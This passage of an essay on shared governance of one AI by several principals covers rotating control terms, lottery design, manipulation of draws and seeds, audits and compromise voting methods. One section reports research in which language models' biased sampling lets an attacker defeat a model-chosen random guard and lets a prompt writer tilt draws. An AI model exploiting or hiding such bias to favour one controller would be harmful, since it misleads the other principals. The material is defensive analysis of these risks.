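Spending caps can protect what the accounts leave out. If the first controller could spend only 40 of the 100 units, the other 60 would grow to 90, and total spending would be 130 instead of 100. But the same cap would stop a controller from spending 60 units on an emergency. *Sovereign Risk with Endogenous Debt Limits* (Arce and Villa, 2026) suggests that a cap can work without being absolute. In its model, governments can raise an inherited debt ceiling if they accept a political or institutional penalty, and the ceiling still lowers the interest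 rates that lenders charge. An AI's controller could similarly exceed its cap by giving up days from its next turn.

Cunha and Ornelas's results suggest that tight caps can backfire when only a few principals take turns. A cap reduces what a controller can take, but it can also reduce what the controller would gain from cooperating and returning to control later. With three principals, a tight limit on borrowing might undermine a voluntary agreement about everything else.

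The consent rule for contracts that outlast a term can also cover other permanent choices. The principals first need to define "permanent", for example as anything the next controller couldn't undo within one term at an agreed cost. They then need a voting rule. If permanent acts require the support of two-thirds of the shares, A can block any of them, because B and C together have only 50%. If the acts require the support of two of the three principals, nobody has a veto, but B and C can approve something that A considers a disaster. Requiring unanimity protects everyone, but it lets C demand something in return for its consent.

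Consent rules can also discourage cooperation on other matters. *The dynamics of political compromise*, the published version of Dixit and colleagues' work, shows that supermajority requirements meant to restrain the use of power can reduce compromise. De Figueiredo finds that in systems where few people or bodies can block a decision, groups cooperate most when they are least sure who will hold power. Doing nothing can also be irreversible, as when a veto stops the AI from ordering flood barriers that must be ordered this month.

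Longer terms are most useful for investments that pay off within a single term. A controller whose term covers both periods will let the stock grow to 150 but then spend it all before leaving, so its successor still inherits nothing. Longer terms also widen the spread of realised shares and, as with the sticky draws, weaken the incentive to share.

The principals should therefore put whatever they can divide into separate accounts and reserve the consent rule for a short list of permanent acts. A cap makes sense for a stock they can measure but not divide.

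One decisive draw needs fewer of these rules. The winner has no successor for 1,800 days, so it has no reason to rush through the budget or to choose a worse setup because successors would find it hard to change. But the losers have no later term in which to retaliate, so no sharing agreement can be self-enforcing. The winner must also hand over the AI at the end of its term, and if it wants to keep the AI permanently, it has nearly five years to arrange that. A principal with a 30-day term has only a month before someone else may take over and discover the attempt.

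## Protecting the draws from manipulation

A principal that can't keep control can still try to win more draws than it should, or arrange for the draws it wins to cover the most important decisions. The simplest way to win extra draws is to enter the lottery more than once.

### Splitting one principal into several

Suppose the rules give one ball to every registered principal, so A, B and C each have a one-in-three chance. If C registers five of its departments separately, it holds five of the seven balls and wins 71% of the draws.

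Fixed shares remove this gain. If C's departments have to divide C's 20% among themselves, they win 20% of the draws in total, however many departments there are. Blockchains, which are public records kept by many computers whose owners don't trust each other, need similar protection because one person can open many accounts. *Verifiable Randomness for Blockchain-Based Lottery Systems* (Ferreira, Zúquete and Bartolomeu, 2026) notes that the blockchain Algorand chooses committee members at random, weighted by stake, which is the amount of its currency each account holds. Spreading the same money over ten accounts therefore shouldn't help.

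Splitting can still benefit a principal if some other rule counts principals. If any two principals can approve a permanent act, C can split in two and approve its own. If no principal may win more than one block of processors, C's two halves can win one each. The principals should attach these rights to shares instead.

New members raise the same problem. Suppose C brings in a friendly principal with a 10% share, and everyone gives up a tenth of their share to make room. C falls from 20% to 18%, but C and its friend now have 28% between them. A newcomer's share should come from whoever wants to admit the newcomer.

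### Moving decisions into a favourable term

Terms of equal length can contain decisions of very different importance, so a principal can gain by changing when a decision is made. Suppose one large decision, worth as much as ten terms of ordinary work, comes up at a random point in every ten terms. C's fair share averages 20% of the total value. But C's staff prepare the paperwork, and they can move the decision one term earlier or later by rushing or stalling.

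In the original ten-term schedule, C controls the fourth and eighth terms. It can capture a large decision due in either of those terms or in a term next to one of them, which covers six of the ten terms, or 60%. If the principals instead hold a fresh draw just before each term, C can still react to the results. It gets the decision if it wins the term in which the decision is due, the term before or the term after, and the chance of winning at least one of the three is 1 − 0.8³, or 49%.

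| Arrangement | Chance that C gets the large decision | C's average share of all the value |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody moves the decision | 20% | 20% |
| Known schedule | 60% | 40% |
| Fresh draws, with dates still open afterwards | 49% | 34% |
| Fresh draws, with dates fixed beforehand | 20% | 20% |

Unpredictable draws alone therefore remove only part of the advantage. To remove the rest, the principals need to close the list of decisions for each term before the draw. If a decision on the list runs late, it should stay with the principal who won that term. C can still move decisions between terms before the draw, but it gains nothing because its chance of winning is 20% in every term.

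Closing the list works less well with a schedule, because everyone knows the order years ahead and can plan around it. A, which has every second term, could arrange to make every large decision. Principals who use a schedule should take the largest decisions out of it and hold a separate draw for each.

C can also change the boundaries of a decision. Suppose A wins the draw for building a data centre, and C then argues that the site, the supplier and the power contract each need their own draw. C would have a 49% chance of winning at least one of them, which may be enough to stop the project. A controller can do the opposite and approve a "programme" that includes every follow-up choice for the next three years. Such bundling can be hard to tell from good planning, since linked decisions belong in one parcel. The principals should settle the boundaries before the draw, when nobody knows who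 will benefit from them.

Losers may also bring a question back, as Amar feared. Five draws on the same question would give C a 67% chance of winning at least one, so the principals need a waiting period before anyone can reopen a question.

Controllers can exploit even rules meant to be fair. For example, Waldspurger's lottery compensates a controller with extra tickets for ending its term early. If most of a term's value comes in the first 15 days, C can take those days, return the rest and collect the extra tickets. The compensation should depend on the value C gave up, not only on the time.

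### Honest answers when several draws decide

Honesty is safe in a single draw, as Gibbard showed. With several draws, it depends on how the decisions fit together.

*The Structure of Strategy-Proof Random Social Choice Functions over Product Domains* (Chatterji, Roy and Sen, 2012) studies choices with several components. For example, the AI might need a research project, a chip supplier and a partner university, with at least three candidates for each. There are 27 possible lists of which principal decides what, such as A picking the project, C the supplier and B the university. One decisive draw can produce only the three lists in which the same principal picks everything. Independent draws can produce all 27, and the list A, C, B has a chance of 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.3, or 3%. A schedule gives one list a chance of 100%.

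Chatterji and colleagues call any lottery over such lists a generalised random dictatorship. On each component, it is an ordinary random dictatorship. They prove that every strategy-proof rule has this form when preferences are lexicographically separable. Preferences are lexicographically separable when a principal's favourite supplier doesn't depend on the project or the university, and the principal ranks the components so strictly that getting its way on the most important one outweighs everything else. The lists can have any probabilities, as long as these don't depend on what the principals report. Sticky draws, linked draws and schedules are therefore as strategy-proof as independent draws.

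Chatterji and Zeng (2017), in *Random Mechanism Design on Multidimensional Domains*, show exactly which preferences the guarantee covers. A principal's preferences are "top-separable" if switching any one component to its setting in the principal's favourite combination is an improvement, whatever the other components are. Provided that every combination could be somebody's favourite, all generalised random dictatorships are strategy-proof if and only if everyone's preferences are top-separable. Top-separability is weaker than full separability because it doesn't restrict how a principal compares two options that are both outside its favourite combination.

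Their proof also shows how to cheat when the condition fails. Suppose C wants to buy a telescope and book a launch for it, but would rather have a data centre than a telescope with no launch. A and B both want the data centre and no launch. Everyone states their wishes before the draws.

| Result | Value to C | Two draws, C honest | Two draws, C copies A and B | One draw, C honest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
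| Telescope and launch | 10 | 4% | 0% | 20% |
| Data centre, no launch | 4 | 64% | 100% | 80% |
| Data centre and launch | 3 | 16% | 0% | 0% |
| Telescope, no launch | 0 | 16% | 0% | 0% |
| C's average | – | 3.44 | 4.00 | 5.20 |

With separate draws, C does better by pretending to agree with A and B, because if it is honest, it may get only half of its plan. If one draw settles both questions, C does best by being honest, and its average is higher than with either approach under separate draws. C still wouldn't choose the telescope if each winner gave its instructions after its own draw. If C won the first draw, it would have only a 20% chance of winning the launch as well, so it would choose the data centre.

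### Where the random number comes from

Even if the principals agree on all of this, whoever runs the draws can still manipulate them. Suppose an official who favours C can secretly throw out one result before each term and draw again. C's chance rises from 20% to 36%, and every individual result looks normal. *A deterministic electoral system satisfying Arrow's four conditions* (Sewell, 2025) suggests that voters have some reason to worry about this, and reports from the author's personal experience that most of them strongly dislike random dictatorship.

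In Sewell's solution, each voter writes a six-digit number on the ballot. A computer adds the numbers, keeps the last six digits and uses them as a *seed*, the starting value for a program that produces random-looking numbers. The same seed always gives the same result, so anyone with the ballots can repeat the draw and check it. If at least one other voter picks a number at random and keeps it secret, nobody can gain by choosing their own number cleverly.

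Three principals could do this with single digits. If A writes 7, B writes 4 and C writes 8, the total is 19. The last digit is 9, so C wins if it holds tickets 8 and 9, as before. But if C hears the other numbers first, it can always choose a number that makes it win. Sewell relies on a trustworthy organiser to prevent this.

*Commit-then-reveal* procedures don't need an organiser. Each principal chooses a long random number and publishes its *hash*, a fingerprint that is easy to compute but practically impossible to work backwards from. After all the hashes are public, the principals reveal their numbers, and everyone checks them against the hashes. The numbers must be long because anyone could discover a single-digit number by hashing all ten digits and seeing which hash matches.

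The last principal to reveal can still work out the result first and refuse if it has lost. If a refusal restarts the draw, C has a 36% chance of winning if it is allowed one refusal, and can't lose if it may refuse as often as it likes. To discourage this, designers often require a deposit, which a principal loses if it doesn't reveal. They can also put the numbers through a deliberately slow calculation, so that nobody can learn the result in time to refuse.

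Ferreira and colleagues make revealing optional. If C stays silent, the program uses C's published hash in place of its number, so the draw always finishes. That alone would let C choose between two results, so the program also mixes in the hash of a blockchain entry that doesn't exist until the deadline for revealing has passed. C therefore has to decide before it can calculate either result. The people who add entries to the blockchain could still interfere by leaving out some of the reveals or trying to influence the final hash.

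A *randomness beacon* is a simpler option. It is a public source, such as a state lottery, that publishes new random numbers at fixed times. The principals agree in advance that the number published at noon on a certain day will decide the next term, and they publish the rule for turning it into a winner. Nobody can secretly draw again, because everyone has seen the number. The principals have to trust the operator, so a good choice is one that serves millions of other people and has no interest in their AI.

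### Why the AI shouldn't draw by itself

The shared AI might not follow the percentages if it were asked to make the draw itself, though that would be convenient. In a nearly identical test reported in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked GPT-4o 200 times to choose among three options with chances of 50%, 30% and 20%. It chose them about 98%, 2% and 1% of the time. With draws like these, C would average less than one term in 60.

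In five similar tests, the model described the chances accurately in writing, with only about 3% of the probability in the wrong place. When it had to pick one option at a time, at least 43% was in the wrong place on average, whichever of eight prompts the researchers used. In the model families that Jang and colleagues compared, training to follow instructions made the problem worse.

Models newer than GPT-4o have the same weakness. *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (Zhao, Du and Wang, 2026) tested 11 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 15 kinds of random number. Ten of the models failed every test when each number was a separate request. In September, Żatuchin asked six models for lottery tickets (*Ask a Language Model for Lottery Numbers*, 2026). Out of about 14 million possible tickets, GPT-5.6 Luna produced only eight different ones in 200 attempts and gave the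 same one 101 times. Żatuchin couldn't rule out that stored answers on the companies' servers caused some of this repetition.

A biased draw is also easy to exploit. In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) told models to guard one of four servers, chosen at random with equal probability. An attacker who learned the pattern would succeed 99.9% of the time against Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared with 75% against a truly random guard. The wording of the prompt also affects the bias. Grok 4.5's most common ticket made up 8% of its answers to one prompt and 72% when the prompt mentioned a lottery. A principal who writes the prompt could therefore try different versions until one helps them.

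Letting the AI write a program is better but not always enough. Gu and colleagues found that Gemini models called a standard random-number function but still got skewed results, probably because the software restarted from the same seed each time. Telling the models to seed from the clock fixed this for Gemini 3.0 Pro. But a clock is a poor seed when someone wants to cheat, because whoever starts the program chooses the moment. The AI shouldn't invent the seed either. *Mutual Debiasing via Dual-Seed Comparison for Probabilistic Sampling in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that every model tested favoured certain characters when writing "random" strings.

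Capable models do well at converting a random number they are given into a choice. A few lines of ordinary code do the same, and anyone can check them. Using code also avoids a conflict of interest, because the AI works for the current controller, who may lose the next draw.

### Two lotteries that failed

A lottery can be unfair even if nobody cheats. In 1969, the United States drew birthdays to set the order of conscription for 1970. The draw took place on 1 December, five days after President Nixon signed the order. Officials sealed 366 dates in capsules, loaded them month by month and didn't mix them thoroughly before drawing them from a bowl. December birthdays got an average position of about 122, compared with an expected 183.5 in a fair draw, so the army was more likely to call up men born late in the year.

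Fienberg (1971), in *Randomization and Social Affairs*, concludes from the 1970 draft lottery that mixing capsules in a bowl doesn't easily produce randomness. Starr (1997), in *Nonrandom Risk*, uses the lottery's results as a classroom exercise because many statistical methods can show that they weren't random.

According to Hanley's *Lest We Forget* (2020), the United States held 13 draft lotteries between 1917 and 1975, and two of them had problems. One was the 1940 lottery, but its "doubly robust" selection scheme kept the overall result random. The principals can get similar protection by shuffling the ticket numbers among themselves before drawing one. If the shuffle and the draw are independent, the result is fair as long as either one works.

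The second failure was a programming error in the US diversity visa lottery, which gives people from around the world a chance to immigrate. Almost 15 million people applied for 2012, and the State Department posted the results online on 1 May 2011. According to a ruling by the D.C. Circuit (2012), a federal appeals court, the department closed the website on 5 May after complaints that nearly all the winners had applied on the first two days of the application period. It soon voided the results because the law required a random selection and more than 90% of the winners had applied on those two days. About 22,000 people had already seen that they had won.

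The department fixed the program and drew again from the same entries, CBS News reported. Some of the original winners sued and lost, according to IEEE Spectrum's *US State Department Diversity Lottery Fiasco Root Causes Explained*. Unlike a secret re-draw, the new draw was public and had a stated reason. But principals sharing an AI would have a strong motive to look for faults after losing. If C could get one losing result voided each time, its chance would again be 36%. The principals should therefore test the software on dummy entries first and agree in advance on which faults void a draw, who decides and how long anyone has to complain.

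### What an audit can detect

Statistics exposed both failures because there were hundreds or thousands of results to examine. A single decisive draw gives an auditor only one result. A win for C would be no evidence of cheating, since C wins a fair draw a fifth of the time. The auditor can only check the procedure: whether the principals published the tickets and rules beforehand, whether the seed came from the agreed source, and whether running the program again gives the same winner.

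With many draws, an auditor can also compare C's wins with its share. The next table shows how many independent draws the auditor needs for an 80% chance of detecting that C's chance of winning is too high, using a test with a 5% false-alarm rate.

| C's true chance, instead of 20% | Draws needed | Time with 30-day terms |
|---|---|---|
| 22% | 3,200 | 260 years |
| 25% | 530 | 43 years |
| 30% | 137 | 11 years |
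| 36% | 55 | 4.5 years |

So sixty draws would probably be enough to catch an official who secretly redraws once before every term, but only near the end of the 1,800 days. They would almost certainly be too few to detect an increase to 22%. Shorter terms help, but even with daily draws, detecting that increase would take nearly nine years.

A careful cheat would rig only the important draws. If C guarantees itself the six most valuable terms and leaves the other 54 draws alone, it wins about 17 terms on average instead of 12. The test raises an alarm only at 19 or more wins, so it misses the cheating nearly three times in four. If the auditor had listed those six terms in advance, the fraud would be obvious, because C would win all six in fair draws only about 64 times in a million.

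Auditors should also look for patterns that totals can't show, as the people who complained about the visa lottery did when they compared application dates. For an AI, auditors could check whether controllers win the next draw too often and whether results depend on the order of names in the program. Each extra test raises the chance of a false alarm. Żatuchin found that combining two tests of lottery numbers would raise the false-alarm rate from the intended 5% to between 6.1% and 7.7%. Auditors should therefore choose the tests before seeing the results and adjust for how many there are.

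Ferreira and colleagues ran 10,000 trial lotteries with five entrants each, and the wins were spread as evenly as chance would predict. These were simulations on a local test network, so they show that the program is fair when everyone follows the rules. Only an analysis of the procedure can show whether a determined entrant could manipulate the draw. A schedule is much easier to audit than a lottery, since anyone with the shares and the rule can work out who should be in control.

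### Whether people accept a lottery

A draw can be unpopular even if it is fair and easy to check. In *Rituals of Reason*, Bouacida and Foucart (2022) tested this with 1,324 people recruited online. Half of each group would receive an extra $1.60, and the group voted on how to choose them. One option was always a lottery based on whether the digits in the next day's Washington, D.C. state lottery were odd or even. The other option was rock-paper-scissors, guessing which paintings one of the researchers preferred, or an obscure formula based on a time of day.

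About 61% preferred rock-paper-scissors or the paintings to the lottery, but only 43% preferred the formula. Overconfidence doesn't explain this, because participants were no more likely to expect to do better in the alternative than in the lottery, and their predictions were unrelated to how well they did. Bouacida and Foucart borrow an explanation from Elster, who thought people would rather go through the "rituals of reason" than admit that reason can't settle a question.

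Whether a game rewards merit may matter less to people than playing it. In one version of the study, participants chose their moves for rock-paper-scissors and then learned that the money would go to the worse half of the players. They still preferred the game to the lottery about as often as before, although some may not have noticed the change.

Letting participants choose their own sequence of odd and even digits raised support for the lottery from 39% to 50%, though the choice couldn't change their chances. Procedures in which each principal contributes a secret number involve principals in a similar way, but here the choice has a practical purpose, because a principal who picks its number at random helps protect itself against manipulation by the others.

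Other experiments that Bouacida and Foucart cite found that people see lotteries as fair and accept unequal results more readily when a lottery produced them. But lotteries have met strong resistance in practice. French-speaking Belgium began using them to assign places at oversubscribed secondary schools in 2009 and dropped them after a year, when parents and the media attacked the "lottery law".

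A designer can infer little from these results about how A, B and C would vote. The stakes in the experiment were small, everyone had the same chance, and nobody could choose to divide the money equally. Principals sharing an AI can choose a partition, and a principal that dislikes lotteries will probably ask for it.

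## Trades and compromises that improve on the draws

A principal that dislikes lotteries can keep the draws as a fallback and look for a deal that every principal prefers to them, rather than hold out for a partition. If a single draw decides everything, the principals have to make any deal beforehand, because afterwards the losers have nothing to offer. With 60 draws, each principal can trade its chances of winning future terms until nearly the end.

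### Giving up the smaller decision

Suppose the principals must decide where to build a data centre and which disease to study. B and C agree on both questions and disagree with A, so each side has a 50% chance of winning any draw. A values getting its way at 8 on the site and 2 on the disease, while B and C value it at 2 on the site and 8 on the disease.

| Arrangement | Average value to A | Average value to B and to C |
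|---|---|---|
| A fresh draw for each decision | 5 | 5 |
| One draw for both | 5 | 5 |
| A picks the site, B and C pick the disease | 8 | 8 |

Fresh draws give each side only the decision it cares less about a quarter of the time, and that decision is worth 2 to it. A single draw for both decisions avoids this outcome but leaves one side with nothing. If each side instead lets the other make the decision it cares less about itself, both are certain to get 8.

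A small principal can trade too. Suppose B now shares A's wishes and values, and C has two of the ten balls in the urn. The draws are worth 8 each to A and B, and 2 to C. Simply exchanging decisions would still leave A with 8, so A has no reason to agree. But C could give up its two balls in the site draw for four extra balls in the disease draw. A and B would then be certain to decide the site and have a 40% chance of deciding the disease, worth 8.8 in total to each. C would have a 60% chance of deciding the disease, worth 4.8.

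Balls are easier to trade than promises because whoever runs the draws puts the agreed balls in the urn. Neither side has to trust the other later, as they would in a deal about the common stock. Agreeing on how many balls C should receive is harder. Both sides gain if C receives between one and seven extra balls, so C has a reason to pretend that it cares about the site to get more of them.

### A parliament that votes by lot

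Principals can also compromise within a single decision. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) describes a way to do this for one person who is unsure which moral theory is right. The person imagines a parliament where each theory has delegates in proportion to how likely the person thinks it is. The delegates negotiate and vote, and the person does what they decide. The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested the basic idea in 2006 and developed it with Ord.

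Newberry and Ord prefer proportional chances voting, in which an option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. Each delegate has one vote on each motion. Before voting, delegates can trade votes on one motion for votes on another, propose new options, or agree to back a compromise.

In their example, Kira is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. She would enjoy the pie most, and she has 40% confidence in a theory that counts only human welfare. Her other three theories reject the pie: one also counts the welfare of pigs but not clams (30%), one counts the welfare of both (10%), and one forbids eating pork (20%). Kira would choose the pie if she followed her most likely theory, and the linguine if she took the option most likely to be permissible. Newberry and Ord expect the parliament to choose the curry, which few delegates rank first but none strongly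 oppose.

The lottery encourages compromise because each vote for an option you hate adds to the chance that you will get it. For example, A, B and C would all gain by agreeing to vote for the compromise project that each values at 0.6. A principal with 51% of the votes could ignore the others under majority rule, but under proportional chances voting even a principal with 80% should accept a compromise that it values above 0.8.

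A lottery can still pick an option that almost everyone rejects. To avoid this, Newberry and Ord suggest that the delegates negotiate and vote as if a lottery will decide, but that the person then takes the option with the most votes. This works for imaginary delegates, who believe whatever the person stipulates. Newberry and Ord acknowledge that delegates in a real parliament would realise that the lottery won't decide. A would realise that it wins whenever B and C fail to unite, and would have much less reason to compromise. If the talks failed, C would get nothing, as it would under the similar method that Kaczmarek and colleagues describe.

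Newberry and Ord accept that proportional chances voting is mathematically similar to random dictatorship, but argue that "dictator" is the wrong word for someone whose vote may already reflect a bargain. That seems fair, but it means the improvement over random dictatorship comes mostly from negotiation. If the talks fail, the principals are back to an ordinary random dictatorship, with its potentially large welfare losses. Negotiation also weakens the guarantee of honesty, because a principal that exaggerates its dislike of one compromise may get a better one.

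Newberry and Ord see a dilemma in how much the parliament should decide at once. If it takes decisions one at a time, its choices can be circular, and it can end up with a sequence that every delegate likes less than another available sequence. In the example of the data centre and the disease, separate draws average 5 for each side when both could have had 8. The number of delegates depends only on how likely each theory is, so a separate vote can't take account of which side cares more. A single session covering every decision would solve this, but it would be unmanageable, because three possible projects for each of 60 terms make about 4 × 10²⁸ plans. Newberry and Ord settle for common sense and would convene the parliament when the moral stakes are significant and the options fairly clear. Principals sharing an AI could negotiate once a year about the decisions they can foresee and leave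 the rest to the draws.

### Making compromise safe

Many draws can even out luck without producing any agreement. In *Efficient democratic decisions via nondeterministic proportional consensus*, Heitzig and Simmons (2020) give the example of two newlyweds. Few couples would toss a coin to decide which spouse should be the household's dictator. Tossing a coin for each everyday decision would be better, because the stakes are lower and the advantages even out, but it wouldn't lead the couple to compromise.

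A compromise can fail even if everyone prefers it to the draw, because each principal may do better by letting the others compromise. Suppose A and B vote for the 0.6 project and C votes for its own. C then averages 0.68, more than it would get by joining them. A averages 0.48, less than the draw would give it, so A would withdraw if it expected C to do this.

Heitzig, Simmons and Constantino (2024) propose Maximal Partial Consensus, or MaxParC, in *Fair group decisions via non-deterministic proportional consensus*. It lets voters make their support for an option conditional on other people's. Everyone rates each option from 0 to 100, and a rating of 30 means "I approve this if fewer than 30% of voters don't approve it." To find out who approves an option, the counter sorts the ballots from lowest to highest rating and looks for the first voter whose condition would hold if everyone lower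 down refused. That voter and everyone higher up approve. The counter then draws one ballot at random and, from the options its owner approves, picks the one with the most approval overall.

With ten ballots, rating an option 10 means approving it only if everybody else does. If A, B and C all give the compromise a 10, it wins for certain. If C drops its rating to 0, 20% of the ballots no longer approve the compromise, so the other eight stop counting as approvals too. Every ballot then counts for its owner's own project, and C gets 0.2 instead of 0.6. The method also allows partial compromises. If A and B share a second choice that C hates, they can both rate it 30, and it will win 80% of the time while C's project wins the other 20%.

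Heitzig and colleagues prove that, in a model with three factions, ratings like these are stable if each faction values the compromise above its own chance in the draw and no pair has a better deal available. No faction or group of factions can then gain by changing its ratings, even if one faction has a majority.

Their other method, the Nash Lottery, does the bargaining automatically. It is a version of the product rule that Aziz and colleagues studied, using ratings. For A, B and C, it chooses the chances that maximise:

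0.5 × log(A's average) + 0.3 × log(B's average) + 0.2 × log(C's average)

Without a compromise, the best chances are 50%, 30% and 20% for A, B and C. If a compromise is worth 0.6 to everybody, the best plan is to choose it for certain. If it is worth only 0.4, A would refuse it because the draw gives A 0.5. The Nash Lottery would then give the compromise five chances in six and A's own project one in six. A still gets 0.5, while B and C get 0.33 each, more than they would get from the draw.

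MaxParC has the advantage that people can count the votes by hand. Under MaxParC, raising one option's rating also never helps a different option, though it sometimes does in the Nash Lottery.

Heitzig and colleagues compared ten voting methods on almost three million simulated decisions, varying the number of voters and options, the pattern of preferences and voters' attitudes to risk. Some voters were honest, some were lazy, and some voted strategically and changed their ballots in response to the others. In the table, a voter's satisfaction is 100% if their favourite wins and 0% if their least favourite does.

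| Method | Average satisfaction | Randomness, compared with drawing a ballot | Decisions with a certain winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawing one ballot | 57% | 100% | – |
| Nash Lottery | 61% | 77% | 11% |
| MaxParC | 61% | 56% | 19% |
| Plurality, approval, range and instant-runoff voting | 67% | Ties only | Nearly all |

Heitzig and colleagues suggest that MaxParC would rarely use coin flips, but in their own simulations chance played a part in about four out of five decisions. The majority methods produced somewhat more welfare on average, though not by every measure, and also more inequality. In over three-quarters of the decisions, range voting, which adds up ratings, left a gap between the average and the worst-off voter that was at least seven times the average loss from using MaxParC instead.

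In an online experiment, 616 people voted in groups of five on how to divide small payments. After eight rounds of plurality voting and eight of MaxParC, 32% chose MaxParC for the final two rounds. Self-interest alone would have led 44.8% to choose it. People who were usually in the majority preferred plurality voting, as did those who found MaxParC difficult. A designer should therefore expect the most resistance to MaxParC from whichever principal expects to win ordinary votes.

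### Rationing strong claims

The principals could trade across decisions more easily if they could trust each other's claims about what matters most to them. In *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions*, Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007) get honest claims by limiting how often each person can claim that a decision matters a lot to them.

In their voting example, two people face yes-or-no decisions. Each person is equally likely to want either answer, and equally likely to value getting it at 1 or 2. Ideally, the person who cares more would win each disagreement. With only one decision, both would claim to value their answer at 2, so they can do no better than voting and tossing a coin if they disagree.

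If 60 decisions are linked, each person must report a strong yes, a weak yes, a weak no and a strong no exactly 15 times each, and the rule treats the reports as true. Someone who claims a strong preference on a minor decision has one fewer to use on a decision that matters. When the two people disagree, each person's average value rises from 0.75 with a coin toss to 0.875. Their true preferences will seldom split exactly into fifteens, so each person has to misreport about five of the 60. With 600 decisions, the share they must misreport falls to about 3%.

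Jackson and Sonnenschein prove that the method works for any rule that is efficient on average. As the number of decisions grows, a person who is as truthful as the quotas allow gets close to what the ideal rule would provide, whatever the others do. Groups that collude gain almost nothing, and nobody has to pay anyone. *Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007)* (Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel, 2022) loosened a bound in the definition of truthfulness, but the theorem still holds.

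A, B and C might struggle to meet the conditions. The decisions must be separable and independent, and the designer must know how often each principal will care strongly about a decision. The principals also have to report on all 60 decisions at once. If the decisions arrive one at a time, C has to guess whether a more important one is still to come.

Taking turns to choose is a simpler way to get some of the same benefit. Jackson and Sonnenschein cite McAfee's 1992 result that, under some symmetry assumptions, people who take turns picking objects come close to full efficiency when there are many objects. A schedule for the AI could work like this if each turn let a principal pick any remaining parcel, not just the next one.

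### One lottery number or one for each school

Cities that allocate school places by lottery have had to choose between one draw, which gives each child a single number for all schools, and many draws, which give each child a new number at each school. Families rank the schools, and every child applies to their first choice. Each school provisionally keeps as many applicants as it has places for, using lottery numbers to choose among children with equal priority. Rejected children apply to their next choice, where they may displace someone.

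Abdulkadiroğlu, Pathak and Roth (2009), in *Strategy-proofness versus Efficiency in Matching with Indifferences*, describe how they helped New York City redesign its school admissions system in 2003–04. The system places over 90,000 students a year. Officials at first preferred to give each child a separate lottery number at each school. According to Ashlagi and Nikzad (2023), in *What matters in school choice tie-breaking?*, separate numbers seem fairer because a child who is unlucky at one school may be lucky at another. New York adopted a single number for each child, which gave more children their first choice, a difference of about 4%. Separate numbers left fewer children without a place or at a school they had ranked low.

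Amsterdam chose separate numbers, largely because they seemed fairer. After one year it switched to a single number, following a lawsuit by two families who wanted to swap schools.

Separate numbers can easily produce such pairs. Suppose the North and South schools have one place each. Ada and Cleo apply to North, and Ben applies to South. Cleo has a better number than Ada at North, so Ada tries South, where she has a better number than Ben. Ben then tries North, where he has a better number than Cleo. Ada ends up at South and Ben at North, although each wants the other's place. If each student had a single number for both schools, whichever of Ada and Ben had the better number would have the school they wanted.

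In New York's data for 2007–08, Ashlagi and Nikzad found no pairs like this with a single number but many with separate numbers, mostly at popular schools. At those schools, a single number also got children into schools they ranked higher and made the results more equal. This is because a rejected child who gets a fresh number is more likely to displace somebody, who then displaces somebody else. Where there were enough places, separate numbers made the results more equal, as the officials had expected.

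Giving each child a single lottery number can still leave room for improvement when some children have priority at certain schools. Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues calculated that about 1,500 New York students, or 1.9% of their sample, could have moved to schools they preferred without harming anyone. They also proved that no strategy-proof rule can improve on the single number in this way. For example, if families could swap places afterwards, some might apply to a popular school they didn't want so that they had something to trade.

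Under a method called top trading cycles, children trade school places in loops until no further trade helps. Ashlagi and Nikzad cite proofs that one lottery and many separate ones are equivalent under this method.

School lotteries are only a partial guide, since a child needs one place while a principal may win dozens of terms. But if A, B and C each need one block of resources and the blocks differ, they should hold a single draw to set the order in which they choose. If they hold a separate draw for each block, they should expect to want to swap afterwards.

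### A fixed compromise without draws

Principals can also agree on one set of priorities and apply it to every decision, which avoids both draws and handovers. The obvious method is to average the weights each principal puts on different goals, but this can shut out a minority. If 80% of people want exactly the opposite of what the other 20% want, averaging produces the majority's ranking of every option.

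Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *The End Justifies the Mean*, propose averaging directions instead. Suppose the AI ranks jobs by health benefit and discovery benefit. Each principal's weights on the two define an arrow on a graph, and only the arrow's direction affects the ranking. The *angular mean* is the direction that minimizes the sum of squared angles to the principals' arrows, with each squared angle weighted by that principal's share.

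In the earlier job example, A's arrow points 18° away from pure health, B's 45° and C's 72°, and the angular mean is 37°. If the jobs vary evenly in every direction, two arrows separated by an angle θ give the same ranking for a fraction 1 − θ/180° of all pairs of jobs. Using the angular mean, the AI would agree with A on 90% of pairs, with B on 96% and with C on 81%.

Baharav and colleagues prove that the angular mean is within (1 − p) × 180° of the arrow of any group with share p. By the formula above, each group then agrees with at least a fraction p of the rankings in the long run.

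This guarantee covers how many rankings each side agrees with, regardless of how much those rankings matter. In the 80/20 case, the angular mean is 36° from the majority's arrow, so the majority agrees with exactly 80% of the rankings and the minority with exactly 20%. The angular mean produces this split by giving weight to a second feature that neither side cares about. The minority therefore wins mostly when the two jobs hardly differ on the disputed feature, and its 20% of the rankings accounts for only about 10% of the disputed value. A lottery would give the minority, on average, 20% of both the rankings and the disputed value.

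No fixed set of weights can guarantee every group its share within each batch of decisions, although the shortfall shrinks as the batches grow. Principals can also gain by exaggerating. If C reported an arrow at 100°, the mean would move to 43° and its agreement with C's true arrow would rise from 81% to 84%.

Baharav and colleagues tested the rule on data about kidney patients, food donations and the Moral Machine. People's priorities were so similar that every method gave everyone far more than their share of agreement. The researchers then kept only the two features that divided people most. In the kidney data, the worst-off person then got 0.3 times their share under ordinary averaging and 3.3 times under the angular mean. A voting rule that adjusts to each batch did much better than either.

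### Bets between principals with different beliefs

Fixed weights can also be inefficient if the principals disagree about facts. If they share the same beliefs, an efficient policy maximises a fixed weighted sum of their values. Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, show that with different beliefs the weights should change as the AI observes the world:

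new weight ∝ old weight × the probability the principal gave to what happened

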